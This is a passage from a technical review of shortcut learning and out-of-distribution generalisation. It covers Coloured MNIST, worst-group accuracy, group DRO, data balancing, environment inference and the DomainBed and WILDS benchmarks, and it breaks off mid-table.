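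The 66.9% is probably an overestimate. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, point out that researchers have used the held-out environment of Coloured MNIST to choose between versions of a model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observed that most of the gains over ordinary training disappear when the held-out environment is not used in this way.

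The result also depends on colour agreeing with the label in only 10% of the held-out images. If the agreement had been 85%, the colour model would have scored 85% there, the same as its training average. Both models would lie on the diagonal, where held-out accuracy equals training accuracy, and a researcher would see no drop in accuracy and choose the colour model. The shape model has the higher held-out accuracy only when colour agrees with the label in less than 75% of the held-out images.

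Slavutsky and Blei test on several environments: one like the training data, three in which the colour link is reversed to different degrees, and one in which colour has no effect. They report how far each method falls short of the best possible accuracy in each environment. Even a model that makes perfect use of shape alone falls short by this measure. For example, when colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, a model that knew of the reversal could predict the opposite of what colour suggests and score 90%.

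*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) varied the strength of the shortcut in training. When colour matched the label in half of the training images, and so carried no information, ordinary training scored 74% in-distribution. When colour always matched, its out-of-distribution accuracy fell to 0%, because no training image contradicted the shortcut. The paper's method, which adds noise to the shortcut features during training, never scored below 70% out of distribution. When colour was uninformative, its in-distribution accuracy was five points lower than that of ordinary training.

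### Why ordinary training uses a shortcut it does not need

In Coloured MNIST, label noise makes colour a better predictor of the label than shape. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, show that ordinary training can also fail when shape predicts the label perfectly. In their tasks, the shapes have the same distribution in every environment, colour takes only two values, and a linear classifier could separate the classes without using colour. They find two reasons why the trained classifier uses colour anyway.

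One reason a classifier may rely on a misleading feature is geometric. A maximum-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that separating digits by shape takes larger weights as the number of images grows, perhaps because a larger sample contains more oddly written digits. Using colour as well allows smaller weights, because colour can handle the majority of images, where it agrees with the label, and leave only the minority to be separated by shape.

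Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the weights needed to separate all images by shape, and $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ the size needed for the minority alone. If colour is coded as +1 or −1, its weight $w_c$ satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}}\ \le\ w_c\ \le\ \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}-1 .$$

If the minority needs weights only 1/25 as large as the whole set does, $w_c$ is at least 0.6. Reversing the colour then lowers an image's score by at least 1.2, so any image that had a score of 1 is misclassified. If the minority needs weights as large as the whole set does, the upper limit on $w_c$ is zero and colour does not affect the score.

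The other reason is statistical and comes from gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. At first, all examples affect the weights about equally. If colour agrees with the label in a share $p$ of them, the weight on colour grows in proportion to $2p-1$. Later, examples with high scores hardly affect the weights, so the weight on colour takes very long to disappear even when the maximum-margin classifier would not use colour. Relative to the contribution of shape, it shrinks like $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, so half of what remains at $t=1{,}000$ is still there at $t=1{,}000{,}000$.

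To test the statistical effect alone, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which the planted feature agreed with the label in half the images. They then repeated those images until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Repeating images does not change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the repeated version were more vulnerable to changes in the planted feature. This held for both digits and small photographs.

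In the linear tasks, the maximum-margin classifier labels every training example correctly whether or not it uses colour. Its average and worst-environment training accuracy are therefore both 100%, and neither indicates whether it uses the shortcut.

A shortcut can also be hard to see in the data. In one task, most photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a minority had a greenish one, but tint was not correlated with the label. Accuracy still fell by 20 points or more when all test images were greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues traced the drop to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, a correlation nobody would notice by looking at the images.

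### Adding the gap to the worst error

If the average and the minimum can both favour the colour model, another summary of the same figures might do better. Hwang and colleagues propose one for choosing between training methods. A low worst error alone can favour colour, while a small difference between environments alone can favour random guessing, which is equally bad everywhere. They combine the two. With $N$ training environments, and $R_e$ the error in environment $e$ when the model trained on the others,

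$$\text{worst+gap}=\max_e R_e+\frac{1}{N-2}\Big(\max_e R_e-\min_e R_e\Big).$$

Two theorems motivate the formula. Both concern a single fixed model whose error ranges from $a$ to $b$ over all possible environments, of which there are many more than $N$. The first assumes that the errors are independent draws from a uniform distribution between $a$ and $b$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta^2$,

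$$\max_{\text{all}}R_e=\frac{N+1}{N}\max_{\text{given}}R_e+O\!\left(\frac{b-a}{N\delta}\right).$$

The observed gap does not appear here, but it is an estimate of $b-a$.

The second theorem assumes that the highest observed error is within $(b-a)/N$ of $b$ and the lowest is within $(b-a)/N$ of $a$. It follows that $b$ is at most the highest observed error plus $(b-a)/N$, and that the observed gap is at least $(N-2)/N$ times $b-a$. Combining these bounds shows that $b$ is at most worst+gap.

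The second assumption comes close to assuming the result. If the errors are uniform, as in the first theorem, a short calculation shows that the bound holds only about 68% of the time with five environments. To get from one fixed model to the $N$ models of leave-one-environment-out testing, Hwang and colleagues also assume that an additional training environment never raises a model's worst error. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that held-out accuracy can fall as environments are added.

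The experiments are more convincing than the theorems. Hwang and colleagues made 101 versions of Coloured MNIST, in which colour disagrees with the label in 0% to 100% of images, in steps of 1%. They defined a method's true error as its highest error across all 101 environments after training on every environment it is given. A model that uses only colour has a true error of 100%, and one that uses only shape has a true error of 25%.

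They compared 14 training methods in 12 settings, with three random seeds each. The number of given environments ranged from 4 to 24. Colour agreed with the label 10–20% of the time in most of these environments and 80–90% of the time in a minority. For each setting, they calculated the rank correlation between a measure and true performance, where 1 means that both rank the 14 methods in the same order and −1 means that they rank them in opposite orders.

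| | Average error | Worst+gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, range over 12 settings | −0.46 to 0.72 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Rank correlation with six environments, five of them alike | −0.46 | 0.60 |
| Runs in which the top-ranked method was truly the best | 9 of 36 | 25 of 36 |

The average is a poor measure in the setting with six environments because it barely separates a model that uses colour from one that uses shape. A model that follows the majority's colour link has a mean error of 15% in five environments and an error of 90% in the sixth, which averages 27.5%. The shape model averages 25%. The averages therefore differ by only 2.5 points, while the true difference is 75 points. Ordinary training also looked about as good as the best method on average error, although its true worst error was much higher.

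In all 36 runs, the best method was either group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst training environment, or V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments. Worst+gap always chose one of these two, so it reliably separated them from the other 12 methods but not from each other. It chose the best method in 25 runs, whereas always choosing group DRO would have been right in 28. Worst+gap's mistakes added close to zero error, while choosing by the average could add around 70 points.

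In these settings, some of the given environments have the opposite colour link, and the measure is less reliable without them. Suppose there are three training environments, and the colour model's errors are 10%, 15% and 20%. Worst+gap is then 20 + 10 = 30% for the colour model and 25% for the shape model, so the measure correctly selects the shape model. With four environments spread over the same range, the gap counts half as much and the models tie at 25%. With five, the colour model scores better, at 23.3%, and with twelve its score falls to 21%. Both theorems require the given environments to represent the full range of errors. The colour model's errors here run from 10% to 20%, while the full range is 0% to 100%. Adding more environments of the same kind makes the measure favour the wrong model more strongly.

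Hwang and colleagues also tried settings in which all five given environments favoured the same shortcut. On tinted photographs of cats and dogs, the correlation between worst+gap and true performance dropped to 0.25 and varied widely between seeds. On ten classes of photographs with coloured lines added, the correlation was 0.81.

Adding the gap term does not always help either. On the digits, the worst error alone correlated slightly better with true performance than worst+gap did (0.75 against 0.72), but on the photographs with lines its correlation was clearly lower (0.45 against 0.63). Hwang and colleagues also used two standard image collections with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur, and no planted shortcut. Over twelve runs on these, worst+gap had a mean correlation of 0.71, modestly higher than the 0.64 for the average.

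### Dividing the training data differently

The colour model looks good in training partly because the images are grouped into two environments where colour usually agrees with the label. If a researcher pools the same images and divides them by whether colour agrees with the label, the colour model scores 100% in one group and 0% in the other, while the shape model still scores 75% in both. The shape model then has both the higher average accuracy and the higher minimum accuracy across the groups.

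The difficulty is finding this division without knowing the shortcut. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the bias of an ordinarily trained model to find it. They train such a model, $\Phi$, and freeze it. Each training example $i$ then gets a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, which defines a weighted loss:

$$\tilde R^e(\Phi,q)=\frac1n\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(\Phi(x_i),y_i\big).$$

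The algorithm adjusts the probabilities to maximise $\|\nabla_w\tilde R^e(w\cdot\Phi,q)\|$ at $w=1$. This gradient is large when multiplying the frozen model's outputs by a number other than 1 would make them fit that environment much better. For example, reversing a colour model's outputs would help in a group where colour always misleads. Finally, the researchers train a new model from scratch with invariant risk minimisation on the two inferred environments.

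On Coloured MNIST, invariant risk minimisation with the inferred environments gave 73.7% accuracy in training and 68.4% in the held-out environment, compared with 71.1% and 65.5% with the original environments. Ordinary training gave 86.3% and 13.8%. The inferred environments can do better than the original ones because their agreement rates, 100% and 0%, differ much more than the original 90% and 80%. In a second test, on US census records, the researchers made race and sex predict income in training and reversed the link for testing. Accuracy on the test records was 31.1% with ordinary training and 78.8% with the inferred environments.

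The method depends on the first model having learned the shortcut. When Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise in Coloured MNIST below 10%, shape became the better predictor, and ordinary training produced a model that relied on it. In that case, the algorithm looks for groups in which shape relates differently to the label, and the final model learns to rely less on shape, the feature it should use. Ordinary training did well in this range, while the new method failed. The training data alone do not show which case applies, so Creager and colleagues suggest starting from a model whose performance differs greatly between training and a separate validation environment.

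### Planted shortcuts in photographs and text

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to make 152,064 realistic pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In the hard version of its "one-to-one" test, 97% of bulldogs in one training environment and 87% in the other are in a jungle, and the rest are on a beach. Each of the other breeds has its own usual background, and the rest of its training pictures also show a beach. In the held-out environment, every breed appears against another breed's usual background. A model that used only the background would score about 94% on average in the training environments and 0% in the held-out one.

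All six training methods tested scored 98–99% on fresh examples from the training environments. With a standard 50-layer network, ordinary training had a held-out accuracy of 53% to 84% across six versions of the test. The best method, which aligns the statistics of the features between environments, averaged 77.5%, against 70.2% for ordinary training. On the plot, the methods would form an almost vertical line, so in-distribution accuracy would not help in choosing between them.

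In the hard one-to-one test, the most common mistake was to call a dachshund a labrador. This fits the planted shortcut, because the held-out dachshunds stand in snow, as most of the training labradors did. But accuracy was far above 0%, so the networks also used features of the dogs themselves. Lynch and colleagues graded the versions as easy, medium or hard by how an ordinarily trained model performed on them, so the low scores on the hard versions partly reflect that selection.

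Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, created shortcuts in text in three ways. They inserted words that matched the label, inserted words determined by a hidden variable that also influenced the label, or selected texts in which an existing feature matched the label. They applied each method to book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, for nine tests in total. With inserted words that matched the label and with selected texts, the shortcut agreed with the label in 70% and 90% of training texts and in none of the held-out texts.

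In all nine tests, ordinary training had higher in-distribution accuracy, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, and invariant risk minimisation had higher out-of-distribution accuracy, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On book reviews with inserted label words, for example, ordinary training scored 81.4% in distribution and 11.7% out of distribution, while invariant risk minimisation scored 75.8% and 67.2%. Choosing by in-distribution accuracy would have selected the method that did worse out of distribution every time. However, the held-out texts reverse the shortcut completely, which is the case most favourable to a method that ignores it.

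Zhang and colleagues found much smaller benefits with intensive-care records from four regions. They added a copy of the label as an extra feature, with errors in up to 60% of cases in training and 90% in the held-out environment. Specialised methods did only slightly better than ordinary training, and only when the correlation they had added was strong.

Invariance methods also need the shortcut's strength to vary between training environments. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the average agreement at 85% and changed the difference between the two environments. With no difference, invariant risk minimisation has no variation to detect and reduces to ordinary training. A small difference often helped, and larger ones tended to help more. A model that uses only the shortcut would have the same average training accuracy throughout, so that average does not show whether the environments differ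 enough.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, derive how strong a penalty must be to remove a feature in a simple model. For one type of penalty, the feature disappears once the strength exceeds

$$\lambda_c=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma},$$

where $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $\gamma$ how much its relation to the label varies between environments, and $\mu$ how strongly training pulls all weights towards zero. A shortcut that predicts well and varies little, like colour at 90% and 80%, needs a strong penalty. The model keeps the stable feature only if that feature's threshold is higher still. Estimating $\gamma$ is a further problem, because a finite number of training environments does not determine it uniquely without extra assumptions.

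Too strong a penalty can also remove useful information. Grunenwald and colleagues added actors' names to film reviews, mostly Morgan Freeman to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones. They then tested the models on the original reviews, on reviews with the matching actor and on reviews with the wrong actor:

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation, strong penalty |
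|---|---|---|
| No actor added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Actor matches the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Actor contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All reviews pooled | 73.9% | 70.4% |

Pooled in-distribution accuracy was 75.5% for ordinary training and 73.3% for invariant risk minimisation. Ordinary training also lost only 1.6 points between training and test, which puts it close to the diagonal. In the worst of the three conditions, however, it was almost ten points behind invariant risk minimisation. Pooled accuracy hides this gap because ordinary training's gains from matching actors offset its losses from contradicting ones.

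## Perfect accuracy on every training group, poor accuracy on fresh examples

In the experiments with planted shortcuts, models mostly failed where the shortcut had changed. Worst-group accuracy can also collapse when only the individual examples change. A network can label every training example in every group correctly and then get most new examples from one of those groups wrong. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) showed this on three datasets that have since become standard.

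### Three datasets and their groups

In each dataset, an attribute of the input is correlated with the label, and every combination of label and attribute forms a group.

- **Waterbirds.** Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the attribute is a water or land background. In training, 95% of birds have the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
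- **CelebA.** The label is whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the attribute is gender. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training photographs.
- **MultiNLI.** The label is whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". The smallest of the six groups is entailments with such a word, with 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs.

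Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tabulated the correlations. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. In MultiNLI, 76% of pairs with a negation word are contradictions, against 30% of the rest. (Their table swaps the two bird classes. The group of 56 is waterbirds on land, as the counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) confirm.)

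Every test group also occurs in training. The Waterbirds test set has different group proportions from the training set, with half of each class on each background, but Sagawa and colleagues weight the test groups by their shares of the training set when they calculate average accuracy. The averages below therefore weight groups by size.

### How a network fits a group without learning it

Sagawa and colleagues trained a 50-layer image network on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI, until the models fitted the training data. With ordinary training, accuracy on the training examples was at least 99.9% even in the worst group. On fresh examples, accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group on Waterbirds, 94.8% but 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% but 65.7% on MultiNLI. Sampling noise in the lowest group accuracy cannot explain a drop this large, since the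 standard error for CelebA's worst group is about four points.

Average accuracy hardly reflects the failure because the group is so small. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training photographs, so getting 59% of them wrong lowers the average by only half a percentage point.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model of the data to explain how this can happen. Each example has a stable feature that is enough to predict the label, a shortcut that agrees with the label in, say, 90% of training examples, and random details of its own, like the pixels of one particular photograph. The network learns the shortcut first because it is the stronger signal, but the shortcut fails on the other 10%. Without random details, the network can fit these exceptions only by learning the stable feature, and it then does well on fresh examples too. With enough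 random details, it can memorise each exception separately. The training loss then falls to zero, so training no longer pushes the network to learn the stable feature.

For a linear model, Bayat and colleagues prove that in the limit every training example gets the right label while every fresh prediction follows the shortcut. If the shortcut matches the label in 90% of fresh examples, such a model would score 90% on average and 0% on the exceptions. Real networks do better on the exceptions, with the 41% to 66% accuracy given above, so they must also learn something about the hair, birds and sentences they classify.

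Experiments on trained networks support this account. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's prediction for a Waterbirds image depends on having trained on that image, and found more dependence in the minority groups. Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, looked for the neurons responsible for memorisation in a CelebA network whose worst-group test accuracy had levelled off at about 45%. They took photographs of 100 blond men and 100 people from other groups and, for each photograph, removed neurons until the network's prediction flipped, while trying to keep its other predictions the same. Predictions for blond men generally took fewer removals to flip. In about three quarters of cases, removing the neurons tied to one blond man raised worst-group accuracy on the test set, which suggests that memorisation contributes to the failure rather than merely accompanying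 it. They then reserved some neurons for memorising during training and switched them off for testing, and worst-group test accuracy settled at around 80%.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

An obvious remedy is to train for the worst group instead of the average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the highest group loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

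where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. This also minimises the loss on the worst possible mixture of the groups. Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeat three steps:

1. Draw a group at random, then an example from it, and compute the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale all weights to add up to 1.
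3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on this example, with a step proportional to $q_g$.

With $\eta=0.1$, a loss of 1.5 multiplies a group's weight by 1.16 before rescaling, and a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.01. Over many rounds, the hard group dominates training. But once every loss is around 0.001, each factor is 1.0001 and the weights barely move. The adjustments in step 3 also shrink towards zero, whatever the weights. A network that fits every training example perfectly is already optimal on the training data, for both the worst group and the average.

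With group DRO, worst-group test accuracy stayed at 41.1% on CelebA and rose only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues summarise the results as no improvement, but on Waterbirds it rose from 60.0% to 76.9%, even though the networks trained with and without group DRO both fitted the training data perfectly. This is probably because the group weights matter early in training, when losses are still high, and so influence which of the many perfectly fitting networks training reaches.

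Group DRO helped much more when Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting everything. One way was to raise the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other was to stop early, after one pass through the images or three through MultiNLI. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| | Ordinary training, fitted | Ordinary training, fresh | Group DRO, fitted | Group DRO, fresh |
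|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
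| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

When regularisation prevents a network from fitting every example, ordinary training fits the small groups less well because they hardly affect the average. Regularisation alone therefore lowers worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. With early stopping, average test accuracy was one to three points lower with group DRO than with ordinary training. Stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI. In three of the early-stopping results, accuracy is higher on fresh examples than on training examples, perhaps because the training figures include predictions from earlier in the single pass, when the network was still improving.

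Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on fresh examples than on training examples, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with $C$ chosen on validation data. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) address the same weakness more generally by minimising the loss on the worst distribution within a set distance of each group's training data, in case those data misrepresent the group.

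### Balancing the groups and choosing when to stop

Idrissi and colleagues asked whether simply balancing the data would do as well. Their first method, subsampling, discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 224 of 4,795 images. Their second, reweighting, keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often. Worst-group test accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

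| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Reweighted groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| Subsampled groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |

On the image datasets, the three methods that use group labels perform within error bars of one another. Group DRO is clearly better on MultiNLI, where only 7% of pairs contain a negation word. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the shortcut there is too mild to justify the drawbacks of balancing, and subsampling would discard about 96% of the data.

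Ordinary training scores 85.5% on Waterbirds here but 60.0% in the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, with the same type of network. A major difference is how the researchers chose the model. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings for each method and picked the setting and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they picked by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group test accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 for group DRO, averaged over these three datasets and a fourth of online comments. A published figure for ordinary training is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the selection rule. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which refits only the last layer of its networks, reports figures from 20% to 84% for ordinary training.

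Idrissi and colleagues also tracked worst-group accuracy during training and found a gap between training and fresh examples for every method and dataset, regardless of regularisation. With reweighting and group DRO, accuracy on fresh examples often peaked early and then declined, even though some networks went on to reach 100% on the worst training group. Subsampling was steadier, losing only 1.5 points without early stopping or a strong penalty, compared with 10.3 for group DRO. This is presumably because subsampling removes the majority that makes the shortcut predictive.

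Later work supports the importance of group balance but shows that it is not sufficient. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) studied a remedy that takes little compute: retraining only a network's last layer on data kept out of the first round of training. Retraining helped when the held-out data had better group balance than the training set, but not when the balance was the same. The experiments did not support the initial hypothesis that retraining works because the network has not memorised the held-out data. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selected small training sets from Waterbirds. Random selection gave 52.3% worst-group accuracy, and including more birds on the "wrong" background raised this to 63.7%. Keeping those group sizes but selecting only difficult images lowered it to 52.2%. One possible reason is that some difficult images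 can only be memorised, such as those with wrong labels, which Hill and colleagues note are a known problem in Waterbirds.

Researchers now also use group DRO to train language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats levels of prompt difficulty as groups, and *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) addresses changes in the worst data source as the model learns. The standard method can also make results worse. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama models on 448 messages between patients and clinicians to label what each message does. For the three smaller models, standard group DRO lowered the score for the main labels by an average of 1.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A version that gives extra weight only to groups that stay hard over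 many steps improved all four models.

### Which accuracy belongs on the horizontal axis

If the horizontal axis shows worst-group accuracy on training examples, the two standard Waterbirds networks lie at (100, 60.0) and (100, 76.9). Every network that can memorise its training data ends up on the same vertical line, so its horizontal position is almost useless for predicting its accuracy on new data. The axis should show accuracy on fresh examples instead. Average accuracy on fresh examples barely separates the two networks, at 97.3% for one and 97.4% for the other, so the plot also needs a separate point for the worst group.

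Fresh examples of a small group are scarce. If a researcher sets aside a fifth of the 56 waterbirds on land, the test set has only 11 of them, and each image changes the group's measured accuracy by about nine percentage points. With cross-validation, the researcher can test on all 56 by training five networks, each without a different fifth of the data, and testing each network on the fifth it didn't see. As with leave-one-environment-out testing, the result describes the training method more than any single network.

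Holding out part of the training data can't measure accuracy on a group that is missing from that data. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has the matching background, so two of the four groups have no training examples. Models that link images and text still exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy after an extra round of pre-training designed to make them ignore backgrounds. Measuring this required test images from the missing groups.

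### What accuracy on fitted examples still reveals

Low accuracy on fitted examples is informative even though high accuracy is not, because it shows that the network has failed to learn a group. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, report a Waterbirds network of this kind:

| Group | Fitted examples | Fresh examples |
|---|---|---|
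| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

The fitted column shows, without any new data, which two groups the model has poor accuracy on. It also shows that most of the shortfall in each of these groups is already present on the training images, and that memorisation explains only about 12 points of it.

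In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use training errors to find neglected groups without group labels. They train a network briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong and give those examples more weight when training a second network. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises those examples too, and there may be no errors left to collect.

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid this by using errors on fresh examples. They train two networks, each on a random half of the data, so each example is new to one of them. When a network is confidently wrong about an example from the other half, the algorithm often changes that example's label to the wrong prediction, which makes both networks rely increasingly on the shortcut. After training, the examples that either network gets wrong according to the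 original labels form one environment, and the rest form the other. Group DRO with these inferred groups averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy across the three datasets and the online comments, almost the same as the 80.6% with human group labels.

Comparing the two accuracies also helps in choosing a remedy. Giving a group more weight can help when its accuracy is low on both training and fresh examples, as for landbirds on water above, because there is still loss to reduce. If its accuracy is near 100% on training examples but low on fresh ones, extra weight has little effect because little loss remains, and stronger regularisation, earlier stopping or subsampling is more promising.

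## Benchmarks that hold out real hospitals, places and image styles

Every group in Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI appears in training. To compare training methods on environments absent from training, researchers have assembled datasets that hold out whole hospitals, camera locations or image styles. Two widely used collections are DomainBed (2020) and WILDS (2021). Most of their datasets contain no deliberately added shortcut, so a drop in accuracy is more realistic than in Coloured MNIST but harder to explain.

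### DomainBed and its three rules for choosing a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because earlier papers had compared methods using different networks, data and tuning. It contains seven image datasets:

| Dataset | Environments | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 3 strengths of the colour link | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation | 70,000 | 10 |
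| VLCS | 4 collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 wildlife cameras | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles, from photographs to quick doodles | 586,575 | 345 |

DomainBed uses leave-one-environment-out testing. For every method and held-out environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They then compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations:

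- **Training-environment validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on fresh examples pooled from the training environments. It assumes that the held-out environment resembles them.
- **Leave-one-environment-out validation** also leaves out each training environment in turn, and picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the missing ones. It assumes that all environments come from a common distribution.
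- **Oracle selection** picks the model with the highest accuracy on a sample from the held-out environment itself. DomainBed includes it for comparison only.

The table shows accuracy in held-out environments, averaged over all seven datasets, for ordinary training (ERM) and the best of the eight specialised methods:

| Rule | ERM | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0% | 67.2% |
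| Leave-one-environment-out validation | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Oracle selection | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. ERM also beat the best published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They suspect that a larger network, strong data augmentation (such as random crops and colour changes) and careful tuning explain most of this.

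The one-point limit applies to the average over seven datasets. With training-environment validation, one method beat ERM by 2.1 points on Terra Incognita, while group DRO scored 7.5 points below ERM on DomainNet.

Leave-one-environment-out validation gives clearly lower average accuracy than training-environment validation, and most of the difference comes from Coloured MNIST, which has only two training environments, so each validation model trains on just one. Without Coloured MNIST, ERM averages 69.5% with training-environment validation and 68.7% with leave-one-environment-out validation.

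### What the average hides

VLCS consists of ordinary photographs from four collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare their ERM results with the best earlier published method:

| Held-out collection | ERM | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| LabelMe | 63.3% | 67.6% |
| SUN09 | 72.2% | 69.4% |
| VOC2007 | 76.4% | 71.1% |
| Average | 77.4% | 75.9% |

ERM has the higher average, but the earlier method's minimum is about four points higher. Accuracy depends far more on which collection is held out than on the method. ERM's accuracy differs by 34 points between Caltech101 and LabelMe, while the nine methods in DomainBed differ by at most five points on any one collection. The 63.3% is not the worst case of a single model, because a different model is trained for each held-out collection.

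On Terra Incognita, Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different environments, has the second-highest average accuracy of the nine methods but the lowest worst-camera accuracy. It averages 48.9%, against 47.2% for ERM, mainly because it gains ten points at one camera. At the hardest camera, it scores 35.2% and ERM scores 37.6%, a difference only slightly larger than the standard errors.

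### The 2020 finding in 2026

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested the DomainBed finding on models that combine several kinds of input. They trained 7,402 networks to recognise actions in videos, diagnose motor faults and detect sentiment. The environments include different kitchens and motor operating conditions. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods, using training-environment validation, and conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements and that none is consistently best.

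Their results support the second conclusion better than the first. On video and sound from kitchens, the method MBCD had the highest average accuracy, at 64.9% against 59.8% for ERM. On motor faults it came last, at 69.1%, just below ERM. But another method, MOOSA, had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons that used several training environments, by 1.0 to 8.3 points, with a mean of 3.5. MOOSA trains the network on additional tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another.

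These ten comparisons share datasets, so they are not independent, and singling out MOOSA after seeing the results favours it. Even so, its advantage is larger than any in the DomainBed averages. The 2020 finding is still a reason to compare new methods with well-tuned ordinary training, but the one-point limit does not apply to these tasks.

### Hospitals, cameras and regions in WILDS

WILDS contains ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which standard models did much worse after the shift, and left out others, such as some shifts between categories of product reviews. The collection therefore cannot show how common large drops are. These are the results of ordinary training on three of the datasets:

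| Dataset and measure | Fresh examples, in distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
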